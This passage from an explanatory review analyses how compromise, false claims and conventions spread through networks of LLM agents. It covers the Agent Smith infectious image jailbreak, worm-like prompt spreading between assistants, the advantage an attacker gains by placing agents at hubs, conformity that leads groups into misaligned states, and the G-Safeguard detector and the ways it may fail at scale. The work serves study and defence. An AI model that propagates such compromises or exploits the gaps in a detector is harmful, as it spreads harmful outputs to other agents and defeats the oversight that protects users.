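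Gu and colleagues' largest runs used about 16,000, 131,000 and 1,050,000 agents and called the real model for every agent. Running a million agents for 32 rounds took eight A100 graphics processors nearly a month. To save computation, the researchers started each run with one carrier per 1,024 agents, or 1,024 carriers in the largest run. They also tested only one harmful text. After 22 rounds, the infected shares were 95.03, 96.02 and 96.23 per cent, in order of size. The equation gives about 96 per cent for all three, so over this range the starting share determined the result and size made almost no difference.

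The paper's best-known claim, that one compromised agent can infect a million in 27 to 31 rounds, goes further than this. The million-agent run started with 1,024 carriers, so it skipped the growth from one carrier to about a thousand, which would take about 17 more rounds at the equation's early growth of 1.5 times per round. Chance also matters most at that stage. A lone carrier may answer several times in a row without passing the image on, or may lose it before infecting anyone, while such accidents average out across 1,024 carriers.

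The experiments are also a weak test of the threshold because transmission was almost certain and recovery was slow. Gu and colleagues checked the full equation, including recovery, on about 16,000 agents, but they set β and γ themselves and simulated the random process without language models.

The runs with smaller memories suggest that a constant γ is wrong for this system. Each agent kept its last ten images, or only two in the hardest test for the attacker. An agent receives an image only when it answers, about every second round, so a two-image memory should lose a given image after roughly four rounds. That corresponds to a γ of about 0.25, and with β = 1 the spread should level off at 50 per cent, but the infected share passed 90 per cent by about round 23. This is probably because, once most agents are carriers, the new images that push out the old copy are mostly copies of the same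 image. If so, recovery becomes rarer as the compromise spreads, and a recovery rate measured early in a run would overstate recovery near the end.

Gu and colleagues also tried two simpler attacks on the same system, one using text and one using written instructions inside an image, and neither infected any agent. The network was the same in all these tests, so the difference comes from how likely a single contact is to transmit the attack.

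### Later models and defences

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, ran the attack on 128 agents for 64 rounds, starting with four carriers. They mainly used LLaVA-1.5 again but also tested three other open models of similar size. Without a defence, the compromise reached virtually every agent. When each agent checked and cleaned its own memory, the compromise reached at most 5.47 per cent, or seven agents. In the equation, cleaning raises γ and lowers β until β is below 2γ. An earlier defence, *Cowpox* (2025), spreads a "cure" from agent to agent, with a proof that all infected agents recover given enough rounds. The proof does not limit how many agents become infected first, and in the tests by Ma and colleagues, nearly all often did.

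All of these models have 7 to 13 billion parameters and are much weaker than current ones, so their β may not apply to current models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) has the closest evidence for a newer model. It simulated personal assistants that have private memories and are connected only by the documents their users exchange. In its larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, a compromise that began in one document reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants and travelled up to eight steps. The main experiments gave the compromise outside help that kept its copies intact, and these figures probably depend on that help.

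### Misreading the threshold in a small test

Near the threshold, small networks are a poor guide to how far a compromise would spread in large ones. Suppose R is 0.9. The first carrier compromises 0.9 further agents on average, those compromise 0.81, and so on. If uncompromised agents do not run short, the average outbreak totals 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 agents, including the first. That is more than a six-agent network contains, but only 1 per cent of a thousand-agent network.

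In a chain of agents, the simplest case, the share that a compromise reaches falls as the chain gets longer. If each agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing the compromise to the next, an outbreak that starts at one end reaches an average of 4.7 agents in a chain of six, or 78 per cent. In a chain of a thousand, it reaches an average of 10 agents, or 1 per cent.

The next table compares an R just below the threshold with one clearly above it, for complete graphs. In this illustration, each carrier tries once to compromise each of the other N − 1 agents, and each attempt succeeds with probability R/(N − 1).

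| R | N = 6: average share reached | N = 6: runs in which all agents fall | N = 1,000: average share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 6% | 1% at most |
| 1.5 | 68% | 32% | 34% |

With a thousand agents, outbreaks in the first case always stay small, while in the second about 42 per cent die out early by chance and the rest reach around 58 per cent of the network. With six agents, both cases look moderately serious and would be hard to tell apart from ten runs of each. Researchers can estimate R better by counting how many agents the first carrier compromises directly than by measuring the final share, which in a small network mostly reflects the lack of further agents to infect.

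Estimating the reproduction number, R, requires more than a well-measured transmission rate. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested ten chains per condition, each up to five steps long, and projected the results to a large population. It assumed that each agent has five contacts per cycle and a 5 per cent chance of recovery, which gave an R of 21 to 32. With a 50 per cent chance of recovery, the same formula and measured success rates would give about 1.6 to 2.4. The projection also assumes that the population is evenly mixed. In a network where each agent has five fixed links, a compromised agent can directly compromise at most five others, however long it stays active.

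### Links, hubs and the largest eigenvalue

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, extend the threshold to fixed networks in which some agents have more links than others. They use an interaction matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average number of times that agent j would compromise agent i while j is a carrier. Multiplying a list of the current carriers by this matrix gives the expected next generation of carriers. After many multiplications, the numbers grow or shrink by a constant factor at each step. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which replaces R, and the threshold is again 1.

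If all links have the same strength, the eigenvalue is that strength times the largest eigenvalue of the graph. The following values are for an assumed strength of 0.15 per link.

| Topology | Largest eigenvalue of the graph | R with 6 agents | R with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Just under 2 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Star | √(N − 1) | 0.34 | 1.49 |
| Complete graph | N − 1 | 0.75 | 14.9 |

All three networks are below the threshold with six agents, but only the chain remains below it with 100. The complete graph crosses it at 8 agents and the star at 46. The calculation allows a recovered agent to become a carrier again, which matters a great deal in the star, where everything has to pass through the hub. If agents could be carriers only once, a compromise starting at the hub would stop after reaching about 15 per cent of the outer agents.

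Adding a link of the same strength never lowers the eigenvalue and usually raises it, so a developer can push a network over the threshold by adding links between its agents. The main uncertainty is whether links keep the same strength as more are added. Niu and colleagues also consider a fixed sender budget, in which each carrier divides the same total influence among its recipients. If the agents are equally susceptible, R is then the same whatever the topology or number of links. The random pairing used by Gu and colleagues is similar, since each agent has one conversation per round.

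A shared forum is the opposite case, because a single post reaches every agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading schemes built on language models, notes that a tenfold drop in the success rate per reader is cancelled out if the number of readers grows tenfold. It estimates that on a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model it compared would be above the threshold with more than ten agents. This estimate assumes that a post stays equally persuasive as the forum grows. If each agent instead divided its attention equally among the others, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen example, R would stay about the same.

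An attacker who controls the hubs of a network needs fewer agents, even when the average number of links is modest. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested this with surrogate agents, which are statistical models fitted to the choices of language models and take little compute to run. Pairs of agents tried to agree on one of two words, and the researchers then added committed agents that always used the other word. In the most uneven network of 10,000 agents, about half the agents had four or five links and the best-connected had up to 100. The median share of the population needed to overturn the established word was 3 per cent if the committed agents sat at the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest links. A test that placed attackers at random in such a network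 would therefore overestimate the number needed by a factor of about five if a real attacker could choose the hubs.

### Experiments on links and spread

Niu and colleagues tested their threshold in 21,000 simulated outbreaks on networks of 32 agents, without using language models. Every agent in a network had the same number of links, from 8 to 30, and an outbreak counted as large if it reached at least seven agents. In one series, R rose from 0.64 with 16 links per agent to 1.20 with 30, and the share of large outbreaks rose from 4.6 to 19.6 per cent. An increase was expected, but in networks of this size it is gradual, with no jump at the threshold of R = 1, and some outbreaks become large even below it.

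Removing links also makes it harder for agents to correct each other. Niu and colleagues calculated that if each opinion is right 65 per cent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. Under their assumptions about the strength of links, a network with 16 neighbours per agent stays below the threshold if agents accept a false claim one time in three, but not if they accept it two times in three. In the second case, no network of this kind is both reliable and safe from spread. The calculation assumes independent errors, so extra links between copies of one model probably improve reliability less than this but spread false claims just as easily.

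The same paper reports a small experiment with a real model. Six copies of grok-4.3 answered 36 invented two-choice questions in three networks, with 2, 4 and 5 links per agent. One agent started with a false answer, and its report had a stated reliability of 80 per cent. Each of the others had a private source, also with a stated reliability. On average, that agent convinced 0.667 others with 2 links, 1.333 with 4, and 1.667 with 5. In all three networks, exactly a third of the agents that saw the false report accepted it.

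These figures follow almost entirely from the instructions. In all 420 decisions, the model accepted the false report if its stated reliability was higher than the private source's, as it was for two of the six sources. Niu and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how errors spread naturally. It does show that, with the acceptance rate fixed, more agents see and accept the false report when the network has more links.

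The experiment also shows that counting how many agents the first carrier convinces can overstate the spread. In the complete graph, the first carrier convinced 1.667 agents, well above the threshold of 1. But on the 12 questions that the researchers followed to the end, the false answer reached only a third of the other agents, because nobody else could be persuaded. With four links per agent, the first carrier's count is also too high for later carriers. The first carrier has four sound neighbours, but every later one has at most three, because it got the false answer from the fourth. If a third of the agents accept the claim, later carriers in a large network of this kind convince about 1.0 others each, which is right at the threshold, rather than 1.333.

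In *Contagion Networks*, a preprint that Niu and colleagues cite, Liu (2026) measured the interaction matrix instead of assuming it. Liu studied the spread of the kind of preference an agent applies when judging other agents' work, and estimated how strongly each agent's preference affects every other agent in small chains and fully connected groups. Liu concluded that whether preferences die out or take over depends on the topology, not only on the mix of models. This agrees with the eigenvalue argument, but small groups cannot show that the matrix keeps its values as agents are added.

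In one of Liu's control experiments, all agents had neutral instructions, but the estimated eigenvalue was still 1.498, which would mean that preferences spread even though nobody had introduced one. Liu attributes this to tendencies that copies of the same model share. But agents that start with the same tendencies will move towards the same strategy even if they have little influence on each other. Some of the contagion measured in the matrix may therefore be similarity between agents, which does not grow with the number of links.

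### Where the epidemic comparison breaks down

In *Agent Smith*, agents passed on an image as a file, so it was copied almost exactly, as a virus is. Agents rewrite text when they pass it on. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants summarised, paraphrased or left out parts of the compromise, both when they stored it and when they wrote the next document, so without outside help it degraded at every step.

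Degradation of this kind can stop an outbreak that looks unstoppable in a small test. Suppose the first carrier compromises two agents, and the average number compromised by each new carrier falls by a fifth at each further step, to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and then 0.82. The outbreak grows for four steps, then shrinks, and ends after about 22 agents however large the network is. A group of six would run out of agents before the degradation could stop the outbreak. Testing for this effect requires long chains of transmission more than large numbers of agents, and a chain of 20 takes much less compute to run than a network of a thousand.

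Agents can also refuse, as the honest GPT-4o-mini agents in *NetSafe* nearly always did when an attacker defended a stereotype. If refusals are spread evenly across agents, they only lower β. If they depend on the model or its instructions, some agents are practically immune and others are compromised at first contact, and an average β doesn't show the difference. A small test with copies of one model would then be weak evidence about a large network of different models. The one mixed network that Gu and colleagues tested, half LLaVA and half InstructBLIP, was no safer than a uniform one, but they had prepared the image to work on both models.

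An agent can also carry a compromise without showing it. In some failed attacks in *Agent Smith*, the image kept spreading between agents at a high rate, but few agents produced the exact harmful text. Some produced slightly different harmful text, which the exact-match rule missed. A study that counts only harmful outputs can therefore report a low infection rate in a network where most agents carry the compromise.

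The epidemic equation also assumes that one contact is enough to spread a compromise. Many opinions and habits change only after several contacts. The agents in Passaro and colleagues' study work this way, because each chooses its word based on its last five encounters. Unlike in a simple epidemic, a single committed agent cannot overturn an established word, because an attacker must control a certain share of the population. Hubs also had less of a head start than in an ordinary epidemic, where they would be among the first infected. While a convention was forming, they reached a given level of agreement only slightly earlier than the least connected agents, despite having over 12 times as many encounters.

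If agents need repeated exposure to a false answer before they adopt it, small tests exaggerate the danger from a fixed number of attackers. For example, agents might change their answer only when at least two of the five messages they read in a round are false. In a complete graph of six agents, two of them attackers, all four honest agents read both attackers every round, so they all change their answers in the first round. In a network of a thousand where each agent reads five others at random each round, two attackers would convince about one agent every fifty rounds. If that agent recovered before a second was convinced, the false answer would not start to spread.

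## Collective decisions that change with group size

Agents often have to agree on something that has no right answer, such as a name, a file format or a way of dividing work. They can settle on an option that none of them would have picked alone, even if nobody is attacking the system, and the chance of this can depend on how many agents there are. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups ranging from two agents to around 10,000. In one case, groups of three showed only a slight preference between two words, while groups of a thousand always chose the same word. This is an example of a group-size threshold, a group size N beyond which the collective outcome changes in kind.

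### The naming game

Flint and colleagues used the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. Passaro and colleagues also used it in their tests of committed agents. At each step, two agents drawn at random from the whole group each pick one of two words without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what its partner picked. Agents start with an empty memory and remember their last five encounters, including both words, whether they matched and the points gained or lost.

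The points favour neither word. If the partner picks a given word with probability p, picking the same word earns 150p − 50 points on average, and picking the other earns 100 − 150p. Picking the same word earns more when p is above one half, so the best choice is the word the partner is more likely to use. Each agent is asked which word Player 1 should play in a game with Player 2. The prompt doesn't mention a larger group or a change of partners, so a convention that everyone shares can only come from many separate attempts to match one partner.

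The four models were GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B from the Qwen family. Each group consisted of copies of one model. The researchers chose eleven word pairs that carry social meaning, such as man/woman, old/young and Black/White, because they wanted words on which models were likely to be biased. A run ended when 98 per cent of the last 3N encounters were matches, or after 1,000 rounds of N encounters each.

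### A table in place of the model

One round with 10,000 agents takes 20,000 choices, and calling a language model for each would be far too expensive. Flint and colleagues therefore replaced the model with a table. An encounter can go four ways (two words for the agent, two for its partner), so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. For each memory, they gave the model the corresponding prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. In the simulation, an agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the recorded probability. These are surrogate agents, like those in the study by Passaro and colleagues.

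In their preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the table with the real model in two ways. First, using Phi-4 with a memory of three encounters, they had the model write 1,000 answers for each of the 64 full memories. The frequencies differed significantly from the table for 4 of the 64, where about 3 would be expected by chance. Second, they ran whole groups of real models for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results matched the simulations closely. They did only 50 of these runs per group size, or 20 for Llama, so the standard error is up to 7 percentage points, or 11 for Llama, and the comparison could miss a small discrepancy.

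The results for thousands of agents thus come from simulations based on measured choices, and nobody has run language models in this game at that scale. The extrapolation is still more reliable than most, because an agent's prompt doesn't grow with the group. It includes at most five encounters, whether the agent is in a group of three or among 10,000 others, and the table covers every prompt the agent could receive.

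The method depends on the game being this simple. With ten words instead of two, there would be over ten billion possible memories, and agents that write free text have no finite list of possible memories. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents add a short justification for their choice. The groups again developed a bias that grew with group size, but the higher cost limited the number of sizes and runs.

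### From a slight lean to a certain outcome

Flint and colleagues distinguish an agent's individual bias, its preference before any interaction, from collective bias, measured as the share of runs in which the whole group settles on a given word. In groups of 24, individual bias often did not predict collective bias. Llama agents initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" even more often. Llama and GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". Agents of both models initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups mostly settled on "gay".

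Agents with no initial preference can still form a biased group if they respond differently to the two words once they have a history. For example, suppose that after a mismatch an agent repeats its own word 70 per cent of the time if it was "African" and 50 per cent of the time if it was "White". When two agents have just failed to match, the one that said "African" has a 70 per cent chance of saying it again, and the one that said "White" has a 50 per cent chance of switching to "African", an average of 60 per cent. Testing a single agent with no history would not reveal this bias.

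The next table gives the results for GPT-4o on this word pair, from 100,000 simulated runs.

| N | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

A researcher who ran ten groups of three would see a split of about six to four and reasonably conclude that the choice was random. They would need about 200 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 59.9 per cent from an even split. Even an exact measurement at N = 3 would not show that the outcome becomes certain in larger groups.

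Growth can make a system safer or more dangerous. If "African" stood for a harmful convention, 72 per cent of groups of ten would adopt it, compared with almost every group of a thousand. If the other word stood for the harmful convention, the rate would fall from 28 per cent to almost nothing. Group size also changes how the risk is distributed, because a hundred separate groups of ten would end up with a mixture of conventions, while a single group of a thousand would share one.

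In the GPT-4o example, a small group at least leans in the same direction as a large one. Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay" is more troublesome because the reversal appears only with six or more agents. A test with up to five agents would miss it, and Yu and colleagues used groups of six for their main experiments. Flint and colleagues found that the chance of settling on the word that wins in large groups rises steadily with N. Looking for a trend across several small sizes should therefore give more warning than testing one size, provided each size has enough runs to show the trend.

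The group size at which every simulated run ends on the same word varies widely with the model and the words. For Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", it is two agents. For Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still affects the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000. Which word a group favours also depends on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi-4 agents tend towards "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents towards "his", although the individual agents start with nearly identical preferences. A threshold measured for one model and one decision is therefore of little use for another.

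In the announcement by City St George's, University of London, Quadir writes that groups of the same model doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes just because one group is bigger. This is true of Llama's reversal, but in the GPT-4o example the favoured word is the same at every size and only the odds change.

A few groups did not reach agreement. Large Llama groups often failed to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more", and a few small Qwen groups could not agree on "husband" or "wife". The finding that large groups become certain applies only to groups that reach agreement.

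### Why chance decides in small groups

In a small group, a word that leads after the first few encounters, mostly by luck, fills most agents' memories, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. If agents have no initial preference, the share whose first pick is a given word varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 16 percentage points with 10 agents and 1.6 points with 1,000. This chance variation would often outweigh a steady five-point lean toward one word in the smaller group's later responses, but the same lean would usually decide the outcome in the larger group.

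As a rough guide, a lean becomes decisive once it exceeds two standard deviations, or 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. A lean of ten percentage points would then need about 100 agents to be decisive, and a lean of one point about 10,000. Fairly small differences in how models respond to their memories could therefore lead to very different threshold group sizes.

Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the population average. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

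dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j)

The first term removes the agents that had memory k before an encounter, and the double sum adds those that have it afterwards. The number of agents, N, doesn't appear. The equation also has no random term, so a given starting point always leads to the same result. It is exact only in the limit of infinitely many agents, but the simulations show that finite groups can come close.

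The equation has two simple resting points, one for each word, at which every memory contains only that word. A resting point is stable if a few agents who deviate from it return to the common word, and unstable if they draw others after them. For Llama, a consensus on "American" is unstable and one on "Mexican" is stable, so a large group will favour "Mexican". For "less" and "more", both consensuses are unstable, which explains why large Llama groups never settle.

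Agreement on either word is often stable. The stability table in the preprint by Flint and colleagues shows this for all eleven word pairs with GPT-4o and with Phi-4. A large GPT-4o group that had already settled on "White" would therefore tend to keep that word, even though a new group of the same size practically always settles on "African". The near-certain results in the table above depend on every agent starting with an empty memory.

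This is important for a group that starts small and grows. Ten GPT-4o agents settle on "White" in 28 per cent of runs. If 990 newcomers then joined a few at a time, they might adopt the existing word, and the large group would keep a word that the first ten settled on by chance. If they all joined at once, their encounters with each other would probably outweigh the first ten's choice. Flint and colleagues kept membership fixed, so their thresholds don't account for how quickly newcomers join.

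An older and simpler model of the naming game gives agents a fixed preference that doesn't depend on their memory. Its outcome also becomes certain in large groups, but the group can only amplify the agents' initial preference. A developer who relied on this model would have expected large Llama groups to settle on "straight". Predicting the reversal requires measuring how the language model responds to different histories. The table of 1,365 memories provides those measurements without running a group.

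### What the result leaves open

Flint and colleagues state several limits. They used copies of one model in each group and don't know what a mixed group would do. The opposite results for "her" and "his" suggest that the outcome could depend on the proportions of each model. They also let any agent meet any other. In a network with separate clusters, neighbouring clusters might keep different words for a long time, and the mean-field equation would miss this because it has no clusters.

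The "misalignment" in the title is a difference, within the game, between what agents prefer alone and what they choose together. Flint and colleagues say this isn't the same as a conflict with human values or intentions. A group that always says "African" has not done anything harmful. The results were similar with different payoffs, memory lengths and temperatures. But they concern an arbitrary choice between two words, and the researchers conclude only that size effects on collusion, deception and cooperation "can no longer be assumed negligible" without tests.

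### When every agent sees the whole group

Another experiment, in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), seems to give the opposite result. Agents again chose between two arbitrary options, but each could see everyone else's current opinion. Groups reached agreement only up to a certain size. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*, according to a University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

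Half the agents start with one opinion and half with the other. One agent at a time, chosen at random, receives a list of all the others under random names, each with its current opinion, and replies with the opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and earn no points, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree. De Marzo and colleagues named the opinions with meaningless letters and swapped the letters at random to cancel out any preference for one letter.

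The majority margin, m, is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first opinion closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1, and β measures the pull of the majority. With β = 0, the agent chooses at random. Suppose 60 per cent hold the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses it about 60 per cent of the time, and on average the majority stays as it is. With β = 2, the probability is 69 per cent and the majority grows. With β = 0.5, it is 55 per cent and the majority shrinks. The critical value is therefore β = 1, the same as in a classic physics model of how a magnet forms.

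A β above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily a unanimous one. When everyone agrees, each agent still has a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other opinion at its next turn. In a group of N, about N·e^(−2β) agents will therefore deviate in the time it takes each agent to have one turn on average. This number is below one only if β exceeds ½ ln N, which is the condition De Marzo and colleagues use for full agreement. If β is lower, the group can become unanimous only by rare chance, and the average wait for this grows exponentially with N.

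The next table applies these formulas to a few values of β, assuming that β stays constant as the group grows.

| β | Majority in a very large group | Largest group that readily becomes unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | None | A few agents |
| 1.5 | 93% | 20 |
| 2 | 98% | 55 |
| 3 | 99.7% | About 400 |
| 4 | 99.97% | About 3,000 |

Even if the pull of the majority (β) doesn't weaken, unanimity has a size limit, because the β needed to reach it rises with group size. In the experiments, β also fell as groups grew for most models. The critical size is the group size at which β equals the value needed for unanimity.

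De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports the same figures from the published version. The press release gives about 1,000 as the limit for the best models, but the experiment did not find a limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

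The direct evidence is strongest for small groups. With 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement was averaged over three runs with 500 agents but measured in only one run with 1,000. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went against a small majority, which made it an exception to the mathematical law that De Marzo told ScienceAlert every model obeyed.

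In another experiment, De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and gave each about ten turns to change its opinion. If the group was not unanimous by then, they split it by opinion and repeated the process with each smaller group. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and a group of 25 agents agreed quickly. A developer who had tested only those 25 agents would have seen a stable group and missed the failure to agree at 150.

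A group that fails to become unanimous may still have a large majority, or it may have no stable majority at all. At Llama's critical size of 30, the required β is 1.7, and the formula gives a majority of about 96 per cent, which is agreement for many purposes. In much larger groups, where β falls below 1 for some models, no stable majority remains. A study that reports only whether a group became unanimous doesn't distinguish these outcomes, although a system that acts by majority vote would work in the first case and not in the second.

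Agreement isn't always desirable either. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in newer work, groups of individually aligned agents settled into stable misaligned states just by conforming to one another, and that removing the cause did not simply reverse the shift. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints suggesting that conformity can spread wrong answers and unsafe values. If so, a model that keeps larger groups in agreement would also make it easier for a whole group to share a mistake.

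### Reading a long list

One possible reason β falls is that agents lose track of the majority in a long list. Itkin (2026) tested this with the original prompt and six models, most of them newer, in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, a paper on when low-compute simulations can replace language models. A list with 600 opinions against 400 has the same proportions as one with 6 against 4, so an agent that read both perfectly would respond to them in the same way. In Itkin's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority almost perfectly at every length, and β for DeepSeek's chat model stayed at about 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as the list grew.

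Itkin then added the count for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, and β no longer fell with group size. This is the best evidence that the critical size comes from tallying the listed opinions to find which side is ahead, since the social choice was otherwise the same. However, the added sentence also made the prompt longer and the totals more prominent, which could have influenced the choice in other ways.

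To rule this out, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its accuracy did not fall with group size. Itkin treats this as support for a limit on perception. It also suggests a different reading, because a model that can find the majority when asked can take in the list. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found no major loss of accuracy on simple counting tasks with longer lists. GPT-4o may not count carefully when the prompt asks for its opinion. In that case, a developer could change the critical size by rewording the prompt, and the figure of 80 agents would depend on the prompt as well as the model.

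Itkin's critical sizes are also much larger, at about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. Part of the difference comes from how the papers define the ability to agree. Itkin requires β to be above 1, while De Marzo and colleagues require it to exceed ½ ln N, which is 2.2 for 80 agents and 3.4 for 900. As β falls with group size, it drops below the stricter limit in much smaller groups. Itkin also used a newer Llama model and says that the test probably overestimates β in small groups, so the absolute sizes are uncertain.

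The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. Itkin gives DeepSeek's model no critical size, because its β of 1.9 never drops below 1. The condition for unanimity gives a critical size of only about 45 for the same β. Both results are correct, since a group of 10,000 such agents would keep a majority of about 97 per cent while about 270 agents disagreed at any time. The unanimity condition is the relevant one if a single dissenting agent can cause harm.

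Itkin's results also suggest that one value of β may not be enough to describe long lists. All the models always followed a 75 per cent majority at every group size, and only narrow majorities became harder to follow. With β = 1, the formula would give only a 73 per cent chance of following a 75 per cent majority. If agents always follow a clear majority, a large group that starts with one could still become unanimous, even though a large group that starts evenly split may get stuck. The critical size would then apply mainly to groups that start evenly split, as they did in every run by De Marzo and colleagues.

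### Certain in one experiment, divided in the other

The leading explanation for the different results is the amount each agent reads. In the naming game, an agent reads about five encounters regardless of N, so its responses stay the same as the group grows and only the role of chance shrinks. In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, the list grows with the group, and the agents' responses change. Flint and colleagues also note that their agents interact locally, while agents in the other experiment have access to the state of the whole population. Itkin's test with the totals fits this explanation, because GPT-4o's responses stopped changing with group size once the essential information had a fixed length.

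The experiments also measure different outcomes. Flint and colleagues mainly measure which word wins, while De Marzo and colleagues measure whether any opinion wins. De Marzo and colleagues swapped the labels, which removed the preference that makes large groups predictable in the naming game. But when they named the opinions "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels could not cancel the preference, and the formula no longer fitted. Real options usually have meaningful names, so a large group that reads long lists might still consistently favour one option.

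The two experiments also define agreement differently. The naming game requires 98 per cent of recent encounters to match, which allows a few dissenters, while the other experiment requires unanimity. With β = 3, a group of several thousand would not become unanimous, but more than 99 per cent of random pairs in it would match, so it would fail the second rule and pass the first.

Nobody has yet changed only what the agents see. One could do this by giving each agent in a group of 1,000 a fresh random sample of ten opinions instead of the full list. If list length is the cause, β should stay near its value for small groups. There would still be a limit on the size of group that can reach unanimity, because the required β rises with N, but that limit could be far above 1,000 for a model with a high β on short lists.

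*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) comes closest to such a test, though with only 20 or 36 agents. The agents had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Every agent earned something if the group agreed, but half earned more for red and half for blue. Each agent saw its neighbours' colours and, depending on the version, could message no one, its neighbours, or the whole network.

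The six open models agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games with 36 agents, and they did best when messages reached everyone. With those messages, they also agreed more often in groups of 36 than in groups of 20. Since more information helped at this scale, the problem with long lists can't be that seeing the whole group always hurts. The problem may begin only when there is more to read than the model handles well, and 36 agents are probably too few for that.

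The same study casts some doubt on the assumption that everyone can meet everyone. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, the one closed model, agreed in 129 of 180 games without any messages to the whole network. But in a network of nine tightly linked groups of four, with few links between groups, it agreed only when neighbours could send messages. The arrangement of links can therefore prevent agreement in a network of 36 agents, even though this is well below the critical sizes that De Marzo and colleagues found for the more capable models.

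## Defences used beyond the size at which they were built

Network size can also affect how well a safeguard works. Developers still have a practical reason to build safeguards on small networks, because a detector needs many recorded attacks to learn from, and recording them takes far less computation with 8 agents than with 80. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on networks of 8 agents and used it without retraining on networks of up to 80.

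### How G-Safeguard finds and isolates suspects

G-Safeguard runs at the end of every round. It first converts text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Each agent becomes a node with an embedding of what it has written so far, and each link gets an embedding of the messages sent along it.

A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours. In every layer of the network, agent i gets new values

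h_i ← COMB(h_i, AGGR of ψ(h_j, e_ij) over all agents j that send messages to i)

Here h_i is the current list of numbers for agent i, and e_ij is the embedding of the link between i and j. The function ψ combines a sender's numbers with those of the link, AGGR merges the results from all senders, and COMB merges the output of AGGR with the agent's own numbers. After two layers, an agent's numbers also reflect agents two links away. A final function turns each agent's numbers into a probability that an attacker controls the agent.

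In the next round, G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of every suspect agent. The suspect can still read messages, but no other agent receives what it writes. Wang and colleagues point out that some agents may already be compromised by then, so the method limits further spread but does not prevent the first intrusion.

To train the detector, the researchers recorded conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, knowing which agents were attackers. They generated networks with 20 to 100 per cent of all possible links. Training adjusts the functions so that the predicted probabilities match the known labels as closely as possible.

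### Why it can run on a larger graph

This calculation does not depend on the number of agents, because the same functions apply to every agent and AGGR accepts any number of neighbours. A graph neural network can therefore handle a ninth agent by repeating the same calculation, whereas a classifier built to take exactly eight embeddings would have no input for it.

This guarantees that the detector will produce scores on a larger graph, but not that they will be accurate. The training networks had 8 agents, with an average of 1.4 to 7 neighbours each. At the same link densities, agents in a network of 80 would have an average of 15.8 to 79 neighbours. If AGGR works roughly like an average, an attacker's share of the input to a neighbour's score falls from a seventh in a complete graph of 8 agents to a seventy-ninth in a complete graph of 80. A network of 80 would keep neighbourhoods as small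 as those in training only if it had about 2 to 9 per cent of its possible links.

The transfer is therefore most plausible for large, sparse networks, though it may still fail there. A few layers cover most of an 8-agent graph but only part of an 80-agent one, so a pattern that the detector learned from whole groups may not appear in the part its layers cover.

### From 8 agents to 80

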